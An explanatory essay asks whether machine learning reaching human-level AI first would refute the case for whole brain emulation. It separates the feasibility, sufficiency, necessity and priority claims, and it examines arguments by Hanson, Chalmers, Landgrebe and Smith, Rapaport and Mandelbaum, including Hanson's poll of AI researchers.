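# Would machine learning reaching human level first refute the case for brain emulation?

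## Brain emulation and the other routes to general AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to make an intelligent machine by scanning a particular brain in fine detail, building a computer model from the scan and running the model, which should then behave as the original brain would. Nobody has done this for a human brain, but the economist Robin Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* (2016) that "many think the first truly smart robots will be brain emulations", meaning the first machines with human-level general intelligence. Machine learning is a different route, in which developers train general algorithms on data without copying a brain.

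Machine learning reaching human level first would refute part of the case for brain emulation. It would contradict the claim that emulation had to come first, but leave open whether anyone can emulate a human brain. How much of the case it would refute depends on what each writer claimed and on what counts as "human level" and "first".

The neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, according to Carboncopies, the organisation he and Suzanne Gildert founded in 2010 to advance the research. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2008) was the first technical survey of what the project would take. It followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that Koene and Hanson both attended. Hanson calls a working emulation of a particular human brain an "em", and his book describes an economy run by ems.

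These people do not all make the same claim. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a magazine reply from the days of GPT-3 and DALL-E, Hanson guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI built on large language models to reach human level first. His book instead assumes cheap emulations and works out what would follow, and he has said that this scenario may not happen. Sandberg and Bostrom listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

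### What an emulation needs

Answering the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared brain emulation to one way of moving a program that runs only on an old computer to a new one. Programmers could watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new program based on that guess. They could also write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then run the old program on it unchanged. Hanson compared brain emulation to this second method, which is attractive because nobody has to understand the old software.

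For a brain, the method has three requirements:

- **A scan.** It must record, in fine spatial and chemical detail, which cells of which type sit where and connect to what.
- **Models of the cells.** For every kind of brain cell there must be a model of how it takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out, as Hanson put it in a talk on *The Age of Em*.
- **Computing power.** The computers must be fast, parallel and cheap enough to run all the cell models together.

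Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work slightly differently, into scanning, translation and simulation. In translation, software turns the raw images into a model. It corrects distortions, traces each cell through the images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimates the numerical settings of every part. Simulation includes a body and some surroundings, so that the brain has input and something to move. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds the recording of living brains to the list. A wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly or how fast the neurons respond, so modellers need recordings of activity to set those values and check the result.

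The cell models also have to cover change over time. A model with fixed synapses might process information for a short while, but it could not learn or form new memories, which is a serious gap in a machine meant to match people at intellectual work. The 2026 forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds this limitation in most demonstrations so far.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven possible levels of detail for brain emulation, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. Lower levels require less understanding of the brain but more data and computing power. Modelling a brain region as one module requires knowing what the region computes, which is very hard to work out. Modelling molecules requires only physics that is fairly well understood, but the amount of measurement and computation needed looks impossible. Someone who understood the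 brain well enough to work at the top level could simply write the program, and Sandberg and Bostrom label that level "Classic AI".

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought brain emulation would need an intermediate level of detail, ranging from networks of spiking neurons (neurons modelled by the timing of their electrical pulses) to models that add ion channels and chemical concentrations inside cell compartments. They thought this would require scanning at a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across.

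The comparison with old software is weakest on the question of which level to copy. Someone who emulates a computer knows the level, because engineers designed the machine so that its logic does not depend on the details of the currents inside it. Nobody designed the brain that way, so Sandberg and Bostrom have to assume what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, the finer detail stops mattering to the larger behaviour. They also concede that the builders would need enough understanding to decide which data matter and to recognise when a model has gone wrong. Hanson's point therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that emulation needs much less insight into how intelligence works than writing an intelligent program from scratch, but much more knowledge of cells.

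Brain emulation can also succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale starts with a parts list and a complete scan, which are steps towards an emulation. A higher level is a model that shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and above that is a model recognisably like one individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. They place consciousness and personal identity at the top but set them aside as poorly understood. Carboncopies defines emulation more strictly, to include the experience that the original brain produced. For a race to human-level AI, the species-typical level would be enough, because an emulation that had lost the original person's memories could still learn a job.

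### Emulation and simulation

In everyday speech a simulation of a brain and an emulation of a brain sound like the same thing. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them with a short piece of mathematics. Let a system have an internal state $x(t)$ that changes step by step under inputs $I$, and let it produce outputs $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

Suppose a second system has its own rule $F$ for changing state and its own rule $G$ for producing outputs. It simulates the first system if, from nearly the same starting state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first system if $F$ is also the same as the first system's rule $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because the internal steps agree, not merely because $G$ was chosen to make them match.

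No copy of a brain would pass a strict test of matching the original's behavior. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the errors in the model need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy would then behave in a way the original might have, though perhaps not as the original actually did.

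Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

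Whether a system is a brain emulation depends on how it arrives at its answers, not on how good they are. A machine learning system could match people at most intellectual work, and even pass for a particular person in conversation, without being an emulation of anyone.

A brain model's size does not make it an emulation either. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulator for the LineShine supercomputer, cites an earlier "Digital Brain" model that ran on 14,012 graphics processors. It had 47.8 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, about as many neurons as a human brain has. By neuron count alone, it would meet Zanichelli and colleagues' threshold for "whole brain", which is at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. But by the time of their report, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole,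 so the wiring of a human-sized model could not have come from a synapse-level map of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat human-scale runs as feasibility tests. These runs provide evidence about the computing requirement, but very little about the scan or the cell models.

### Machine learning and brain-inspired AI

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Daniel Eth describes three main routes to human-level AI. In the *de novo* route, programmers devise algorithms that yield intelligence. People often picture the result as an extension of existing machine learning, so machine learning is the leading form of this route. In the neuromorphic route, or "brain-inspired AI", researchers study the human brain and borrow key features of its architecture. The third route, whole brain emulation, starts from the scan of a particular person.

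The neuromorphic route and emulation both rely on neuroscience, but they need different things from it. As Eth points out, the neuromorphic route takes more conceptual understanding, because designers have to know which features of the brain produce intelligence before they can borrow them. Emulation takes more knowledge of details, and presumably more hardware, since the computer must simulate many processes that a designer would leave out. A discovery about how the cortex learns might therefore help neuromorphic AI a great deal but barely advance human emulation.

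The border between machine learning and brain-inspired AI is blurry. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's language models, consist of drastically simplified neurons, and neuroscientists have used such networks as rough models of brain systems. One could call every modern language model brain-inspired in this loose sense. Emulation is much easier to distinguish by where the connections come from. Training on data sets their strengths in a language model, while an emulation copies them from a person's brain.

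A simulation of a generic human brain, built from what scientists know about the species, is harder to classify. Eth puts it somewhere between the neuromorphic route and emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom deny that a simulated organism built from general physiological data is a true emulation, because it isn't based on a particular individual. If such a simulation reached human level first, supporters of emulation would surely want to count it as a success for their approach, but under these definitions their claim would be weak.

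### "Human level", "first" and "false"

Human-level AI here means a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. Eth similarly describes it as at least as smart as humans "in most or all facets of intelligence". The editors who put the question to Hanson had a stricter test in mind, which requires a machine to match or exceed most humans in *every* learning, reasoning or intellectual domain. A machine learning system that outdid experts in nearly every field but failed at one ordinary kind of reasoning would pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. A perfect emulation of an ordinary person would probably fail the stricter test too, since few people are better than most others at everything.

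Hanson prefers to compare what the world economy pays for human workers, machines, computers and AI. He thinks the time to worry about AI displacing people will come when AI's share of that spending is high. By that standard, a machine must be cheap as well as capable. An emulation that needed a supercomputer to run at a thousandth of human speed might have every ability of the person scanned, but no employer would pay for it.

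Which route reaches human level first can depend on the test used. Suppose a laboratory trains a system that matches people at most intellectual work but costs more to run than the people do. Some years later, before that cost has fallen, another group produces emulations that work for less than a human wage. Machine learning would have been first to match human ability and emulation first to compete with people in the labour market, so supporters of either route could claim that events had proved them right.

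The philosopher Karl Popper's account of falsification guards against this. He held that some possible observation must be able to show a scientific claim to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes but no number of white swans could prove. Popper also insisted that people agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, and he accepted that in practice they may still argue over whether the observation was genuine. If somebody declares a machine to be as intelligent as a human being, that argument could go on for years.

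Sandberg and Bostrom took seriously a similar demand from Nick Szabo, whom they quote. He wanted the designers of any untested technology to list the assumptions that no laboratory has checked, and experiments that would check them. Their list for brain emulation includes the assumptions that a computer can reproduce whatever in brain activity affects behaviour and that a practical computer could run the model, as well as scale separation. All the listed assumptions are about minds, brains, bodies and computers, and none is about how fast AI will progress.

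## The versions of the emulation thesis and what would refute each

Supporters of brain emulation make five claims. If machine learning reached human level before any emulation did, it would affect each claim differently.

| Version | What it holds | After a machine learning win |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility claim | People can emulate a human brain | Still open |
| Sufficiency claim | An emulated human brain would have human-level intelligence | Still open |
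| Necessity claim | Only emulation can produce human-level AI | False |
| Priority claim | Emulation will reach human level before any other route | A flat prediction is false; a probability gets a score |
| Conditional scenario | If emulations came first, certain things would follow | The "if" part is false; the reasoning may still be sound |

Four of the claims are logically connected. If only emulation can produce human-level AI, and somebody will eventually produce it, then emulation must get there first. And if emulation gets there first, somebody has emulated a human brain and the result was intelligent. Write N, P, F and S for the necessity, priority, feasibility and sufficiency claims, and A for "somebody will build human-level AI":

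$$(N \land A) \Rightarrow P \Rightarrow (F \land S)$$

If machine learning reaches human level first, A is true and P is false, so N must be false as well. F and S could still be true, because P implies them but they don't imply P.

### Chalmers's argument for feasibility and sufficiency

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used the feasibility and sufficiency claims as premises in an argument that human-level AI will exist:

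1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest.

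Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ of the body appears to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He argues that we will be able to emulate the brain because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation would emulate any machine. He also points to the steady progress of biology and computing. The microphysical argument is much better support for emulation being possible in principle than for its arriving within centuries, because Sandberg and Bostrom found that the measurement and computation needed for a molecule-level model look out of reach. The third premise, that emulating the brain would produce AI, is mostly a matter of definition, since an emulation reproduces the approximate patterns of a person's behavior and a machine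 that behaves like that counts as AI.

Chalmers sorts the best-known objections by the premise each one attacks. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a successful emulation might have no mind or intelligence.

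Chalmers replies to Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose that an artificial system need not be a classical computer. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, as Penrose holds, engineers might build a device that exploits the same processes. This reply supports Chalmers's conclusion better than it supports whole brain emulation, since such a device would be artificial and intelligent but would not be a computer model of a brain. In reply to Searle and Block, he stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behavior. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and cannot be emulated. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

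The stipulation about behavior makes the sufficiency claim very hard to refute. If a laboratory ran a finished brain model and it did nothing intelligent, people would naturally conclude that the laboratory had failed to emulate the brain, not that emulating a brain is insufficient for intelligence. So if the argument fails, it is almost certainly because the second premise is false.

Human-level AI, as Chalmers measures it, doesn't require subjective experience, so whether an emulation would be conscious is a separate question. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a median estimate of a 90% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, and mentions emulation among the ways to create them.

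If machine learning reached human level first, Chalmers's conclusion would still be true, though by a different route. He notes that his arguments do not show "how AI will first be attained", and he lists machine learning and artificial evolution as other possibilities. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by joaolkf (2012), describes the inference in the same way: emulation seems feasible, so human-level AI must be feasible too. The argument uses emulation to prove that human-level AI can exist. A working human-level machine would make that proof unnecessary, but it would not make the premises any less true. Success through machine learning might even support the sufficiency claim a little, because some people doubt that any computer program could do what a brain does, and a trained program that matched people would remove that reason for doubt.

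### What could count against feasibility

The bare feasibility claim is that people can emulate a human brain, with no deadline. One working emulation would prove it, but no finite run of failures could refute it. This is the reverse of Popper's example, "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans proves. After each failed emulation, a supporter could say that the scan was too coarse, that the model left out some chemistry or that the computer was too slow, and any of these might be true.

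Chalmers's deadline of "within centuries" won't pass in the lifetime of anyone now living, and his clause about defeaters makes the claim even harder to refute. If people lost interest in emulating brains because they already had human-level machines, that would be a defeater in his sense. So if machine learning reached human level first, a later absence of emulations could be weaker evidence against feasibility, because fewer people would be trying.

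Discoveries about the brain can still make the claim much less plausible. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues against the version on which copying the connectome, the map of neurons and their connections, is enough. His main evidence is neuromodulation. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine change how neurons behave, and they can switch a whole circuit on or off without rewiring it. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, all subject to neuromodulation. Researchers mapped its connectome in 1986, yet Mandelbaum thought in 2022 that they still had little idea what its connections do. In humans, drugs can quickly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome, so the same connectome is compatible with very different states of mind.

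Mandelbaum concludes that supporters face an awkward choice. If they say the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, they need far more data, and he thinks the project looks hopeless at the level of individual molecules, even in the medium to long term. Otherwise they have to confront the biological theory of consciousness, defended by Block, which holds that consciousness depends on the particular biological machinery people have.

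One of Block's arguments for that theory uses a memory experiment. Participants briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then picks out a row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report, which is a problem for theories that identify consciousness with being available for report. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few live theories, not that it is true.

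He connects this to intelligence through motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload (his word for a brain copied into software) that felt nothing might want nothing. It would then do nothing on its own, and a billion such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to direct. This seems the weakest part of his case. If an upload reproduced the processes that make a person work, it would presumably work too, whether or not it felt anything. Machine learning reaching human level first would also show that a system can do most intellectual work without human biology, although developers would have trained that system for its tasks, and nobody would have trained an upload that way.

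The argument from neuromodulation is stronger, but it doesn't apply to every version of emulation. Most participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop expected to need more than wiring, and some of the levels they favored include chemical concentrations inside cells. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation could stop at neurons or would have to include individual molecules and their shapes. Mandelbaum has shown that the least demanding version probably fails and that we don't know how demanding the others are, but he doesn't conclude that uploading is "necessarily impossible".

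A supporter who wants the feasibility claim to be testable has to say which details matter. Schulman asked for this in The New Atlantis after IBM researchers announced a "cat-scale" brain simulation. He found the popular claims about it, such as that it matched a cat's brainpower, either false or "so ill-defined as to be unfalsifiable", and wanted people to judge emulation by "falsifiable standards". He proposed that any such project answer four questions:

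- What program does the mind run?
- In what basic instructions is the program written?
- Which structure in the brain is the basic unit that carries them out?
- Which physical properties of the brain can a simulation leave out?

As Schulman reconstructed it, the IBM team's implicit answer was that the neuron is the basic unit, that only its electrical firing matters, and that the connections between neurons hold the program. The team didn't justify leaving out the rest. Schulman pointed out that if the team had simplified the neurons further, the same computer could have run a simulation with the equally uninformative label "ape-scale" or "human-scale".

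Schulman asks for too much when he requires the mind's program, because the attraction of emulation is that it copies a program nobody understands. His questions about the basic unit and the omitted properties are fair, and the answers can be wrong. For example, an experiment could refute the prediction that a model of *C. elegans* with the right wiring and electrical properties but no neuromodulators will learn as live worms do, within their natural variation. If such predictions kept failing at finer and finer levels of detail, the feasibility claim would depend on measurements nobody can make, and most people would reasonably give it up. None of these experiments depends on how well machine learning is doing.

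### The claim that emulation is the only way

Few supporters of emulation hold the necessity claim. Mandelbaum comes close to it when he describes emulation as "the only route to superintelligence that we currently appear to understand", but that is a remark about what people understood in 2022, not about which routes exist. The clearest defenders of necessity are two critics of AI who think emulation is impossible as well: Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Slightly condensed, their argument runs:

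1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behavior, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
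6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, counts organisms, families, the New York Stock Exchange and the climate as complex systems, but not the solar system, a phone or a car. He argues that the behavior of a complex system has no regular statistical distribution, so no sample of past data represents what it will do next. Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" in the mathematical sense, as with the halting problem (no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop). They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

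If machine learning reached human level first, Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion would be false, and so would at least one of their premises. Which premise depends on what "emulation" means. In Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, a trained system is not an emulation of anybody, so it would be a counterexample to the premise that emulation is the only way to reach human level, though it might still be true that nobody can model a brain. Landgrebe and Smith define emulation more broadly, as one entity imitating the behavior of another. A trained system that behaved as intelligently as people do could count as an emulation in that sense. Emulation might then still be the only way, and the false premise would be that nobody can do it.

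They have a separate argument against trained systems. Simon (2023) summarizes it as the claim that current AI systems are only models of data, and that no such model can cope with the world as humans do. If machine learning reached human level first, that would refute this argument as well.

### Rapaport's reply

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023) rejects both the claim that emulation is the only way to reach AGI and the claim that emulation is impossible. He says the goal of AI is to find out how much of cognition a computer can carry out. Emulating a brain might be one way to do that, but a program that produced the same results by different internal steps would do just as well. There is also no generic human brain to copy, so an emulation would have to be of a particular person, while an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the range of human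 ability.

Rapaport distinguishes an *epistemic* "cannot", meaning that nobody currently knows a method for modelling complex systems, from a *logical* one, meaning that no such method could exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need the logical version but their evidence supports only the epistemic one. They offer nothing like the halting problem proof, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. They rely partly on the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who could have been wrong about future mathematics. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

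This seems right to me on the logic, and the ladder comparison is apt.

Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model when people manage with imperfect ones. This objection is weaker, because Simon takes their word "adequate" to mean accurate enough for the task at hand, which is a much lower standard than perfection. But the lower standard also makes their premise easier to refute. If the premise is that no model can be accurate enough for a given task, a single machine that does the task refutes it.

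In July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT and similar programs only appeared to understand language, and he expected AGI to need machine learning combined with explicit reasoning and common sense.

### Denying that the winner is intelligent

Landgrebe and Smith have not changed their position since ChatGPT appeared. The publisher's description of the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) says that the core argument "remains the same", and another description adds that the book's arguments already apply to large language models. According to *Show Notes for Episode 3*, from the podcast publication worldbrainnoexperts, Landgrebe thinks these models produce persuasive language without grasping meaning in open contexts. Someone who holds the necessity claim could say the same about any trained system, however capable, and so never have to accept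 a counterexample.

Their own definition of AGI makes this difficult. It covers an AI that either equals or exceeds human intelligence or copes with problems in the human world about as adequately as humans do. A trained system that coped as well as people would therefore be an AGI even if it understood nothing.

Smith makes predictions that are useful because people can check them. He believes the current approach will never achieve "any sort of success" at certain tasks, including resolving a dispute, questioning witnesses after a traffic accident, interpreting medical scans to diagnose and treat patients, managing a company and anything that involves creativity. He also expects AI models to fail at science, which he thinks depends on skills and judgment that nobody can write down as rules.

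Recent results in mathematics already count against the prediction about creativity. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that large language models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures and solve long-open problems. It is hard to see how a system could do that without some success at creative intellectual work. Collas, a mathematician, regards human understanding as the real product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs as its residue. A critic could use this view to deny that the machines are doing mathematics, but that would change the test from what the machine can do to what people gain from the work.

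Language raises a similar problem. Smith lists "language production and interpretation" among the few intellectual tasks at which narrow AI has already shown the required capacity. Yet the first edition, as Rapaport quotes it, calls mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI". Smith could answer that real conversation takes more than producing and interpreting sentences, but he would then need a test that distinguishes the two.

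The same dispute has arisen over present systems. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they confuse performance on tasks with intelligence and have redefined AGI. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. Marcus can fairly object to redefinition, but the objection applies equally to people who tighten the definition after a machine has met it.

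Supporters of emulation would weaken their own case by rejecting functionalism, because the sufficiency claim depends on some form of it. They also can't consistently judge emulations by behavior, as Chalmers does, while requiring more of trained systems. They could instead say that internal structure matters and that only an emulation copies it. Chalmers himself believes that a system with the same internal computational structure and outputs as a brain would share its consciousness and understanding. But claiming that only emulation produces a mind like ours is different from claiming that only emulation produces a machine able to match people at most intellectual work. If machine learning reached human level first, that would refute the second claim but leave the first open.

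### Priority as a prediction and as a probability

The prediction "The first human-level machine will be an emulation" is refuted if another kind of machine reaches human level first, provided that people have agreed on what counts as human level. Most careful writers give a probability instead, as Hanson does with "a bit more likely". No single result can show that such a forecast was false; it can only make one forecaster look better than another.

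Suppose Alice gives machine learning a 97% chance of winning and Bob gives it 50%. If machine learning wins, the likelihood ratio between their forecasts is:

$$\frac{0.97}{0.50} = 1.94$$

Alice gave the actual outcome nearly twice the probability that Bob did. Someone who initially thought their models of the race equally likely to be right should now put about 66% on Alice's and 34% on Bob's. This is weak evidence, because the race happens only once and it would take five independent results of the same strength to push the odds past 20 to 1.

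The evidence would be much stronger if emulation came first. Alice gave that outcome only 3% and Bob gave it 50%, so the ratio would be about 17 to 1 in Bob's favor. Because Alice was so confident, being wrong would count against her much more than being right would count for her.

A machine learning win would count heavily only against people who were confident in emulation. If Carol had given emulation 97%, she would have given machine learning 3%, and the win would favor Alice's forecast over hers by a ratio of about 32. As Carol's confidence approaches 100%, the ratio grows without limit, and her forecast becomes a flat prediction that emulation will come first, which a machine learning win would refute.

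A forecast of when emulation will arrive should be judged separately. Mandelbaum reports that Sandberg estimated a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. Machine learning reaching human level before then would not settle that forecast, because emulation could still arrive by 2064.

### Scenarios that begin with "if"

Hanson's 1994 article "If Uploads Come First" and his book *The Age of Em* both describe what would follow if emulations came first. If machine learning reaches human level first, that assumption is false, but the reasoning from it may still be good.

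Elementary logic is little help in judging such a scenario. In it, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if machine learning came first, "if emulations come first, wages will fall" and "if emulations come first, wages will rise" would both be true. Judging the scenario requires asking whether its consequences *would* have followed had emulations come first, which depends on economics and on what emulations would be like.

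Critics can therefore challenge the scenario without waiting to see whether emulation or machine learning reaches human level first, because some objections don't depend on the order. Mandelbaum's worry about motivation is one example. If uploads wanted nothing, cheap copies of them would not supply a huge workforce, even if they came first. An economist might instead accept that emulations would work hard but dispute what Hanson infers about their wages.

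## The argument that emulation comes first, and the objections

Hanson's case for the priority claim compares how far each route still has to go. He makes it in *The Age of Em* and in posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and it comes down to four premises:

1. The human mind contains a vast amount of detail that evolution has adapted to its surroundings.
2. When a system holds that much adapted detail, copying or adapting it costs far less than building a replacement from scratch.
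3. AI software has advanced slowly, and at past rates it will need centuries to reach human level.
4. Emulation needs brain scans, cell models and cheap computers, but no theory of how intelligence works.

Hanson told Horgan that the three technologies weren't good enough yet but probably would be "within roughly a century". Since he expects AI by the usual methods to take several centuries, emulation should arrive well before it. He predicts in the book that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive.

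The exact date doesn't matter much to Hanson. In the post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he writes that "even if ems take many centuries, they will still come before" human-level AI by the usual methods. He describes those methods as hand-coded algorithms "including statistics", so he is predicting that machine learning will reach human level after brain emulation does.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI progress is slow, because emulation that takes a century comes first only if AI takes longer. The claims about evolved detail explain why AI might be slow, and the claim about theory explains why emulation might avoid the same difficulty.

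### Copying a mind or building a new one

In a post announcing a bet on the outcome, Hanson argued that redesigning a complex adapted system from scratch makes less sense the more detail it has accumulated and the more closely that detail fits the other systems around it. His examples were bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes. The human mind is one of the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has adapted to human minds. Hanson therefore expects any new kind of mind that inherits most of the human detail wholesale to have a strong competitive advantage.

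He gave examples of useful detail in *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to a review by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Workers who take rest breaks get more done, even though the breaks look like lost time. A wandering mind neglects the task at hand but may notice hidden problems and opportunities. An engineer designing a worker from scratch might leave out both and discover their purpose only later.

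In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If so, no single discovery will produce human-level AI, and developers will have to build the tools one after another.

Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) answers that engineers have usually built a technology before they understood the biology that does the same job. They made car engines by working out the physics of combustion, not by imitating muscle proteins. The Wright brothers took inspiration from birds, but their first plane didn't flap its wings. Power plants burn coal or split uranium and don't use the chemistry that releases energy in cells. Alexander adds that "even slavishly copying biology is really hard".

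The strength of the flight analogy depends on what people want the machine to do. An aeroplane has to carry a load through the air, which requires a few principles and a lot of engineering. If people also expected it to perch on a branch, find its own food or raise young, copying a bird would look more attractive. Hanson could argue that human jobs are more like the whole life of a bird than like flight. Alexander could reply that people once thought the same about calculation and chess, and that employers will reorganise jobs around whatever machines do well, as they have before.

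Hanson's examples also support less than he needs. People keep a city or a language and change it gradually, in place. This shows that such systems are hard to redesign, but not that they are easy to copy into a different medium, as emulation must do with a brain. Moving old software to a new computer is a closer match, but engineers can read the old program exactly.

Machine learning raises a further problem because it is a third option, besides copying a brain and designing a mind by hand. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, and the model picks up people's vocabulary, conventions and many of their habits of reasoning. That text contains much of the detail the economy has adapted to. Hanson's principle allows for this, since he says it is worth creating "new frameworks to allow the transfer of most detail from old systems", and training on human work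 looks like such a framework.

Someone could therefore accept that the mind is full of evolved detail, and that inheriting it is better than reinventing it, and still expect machine learning to reach human level first. The disagreement would then be about how much of the useful detail never appears in what people write, say or do on camera. A scan might capture this missing detail, but if machines can match people at most intellectual work without it, it doesn't help emulation reach human level first.

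### The poll behind the "centuries"

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. His *AI Progress Estimate* describes his return in 2012 to a conference on uncertainty in AI. He guessed there that the field had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

Over the next five years he put the same question to other experts he met, and added their answers to the post. He asked about each subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, researchers could look back and draw the boundaries of a field around whatever had gone well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates the answers, which include these:

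| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level already | Not given |
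| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given |

To get from these answers to a date, Hanson assumes that progress continues at the same rate. If a subfield covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes

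$$T = \frac{20}{f} \text{ years}$$

At 10% that is 200 years, and at 5% it is 400, which is where Hanson gets his "two to four centuries" for a typical subfield. A machine with human-level abilities across most subfields would take even longer, because some subfields progress more slowly than the typical one.

The sample is one weakness. Hanson asked about fifteen people, and they were people he happened to meet. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same arithmetic to his poll and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, with 107 usable answers. ("HLAI" is human-level AI.) Counting from 2020, the median came out as follows:

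| Group | Median years to human level |
|---|---|
| Hanson's poll | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 142 |

Hanson suggested comparing only people with twenty years' experience, as he had done. This narrows the gap, but it leaves only eight people from the 2016 survey, and their median is still less than half of his. Veterans may give longer estimates because they know the difficulties better, or because most of the progress was recent and their average includes many slow early years that newer researchers never saw. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, which favours the second explanation. The two surveys also covered different subfields, and the 2016 one left out analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

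Alexander objects that Hanson chose his evidence selectively. Hanson acknowledges in the book that AI researchers, when surveyed, generally expect human-level AI in less than fifty years. Some of those surveys had hundreds of respondents, but he sets them aside in favour of informal conversations. *Alexander on Age of Em* doesn't answer this objection. Hanson says there that the likelihood of his scenario is an auxiliary topic, and that he claims less expertise on it than on the scenario's consequences.

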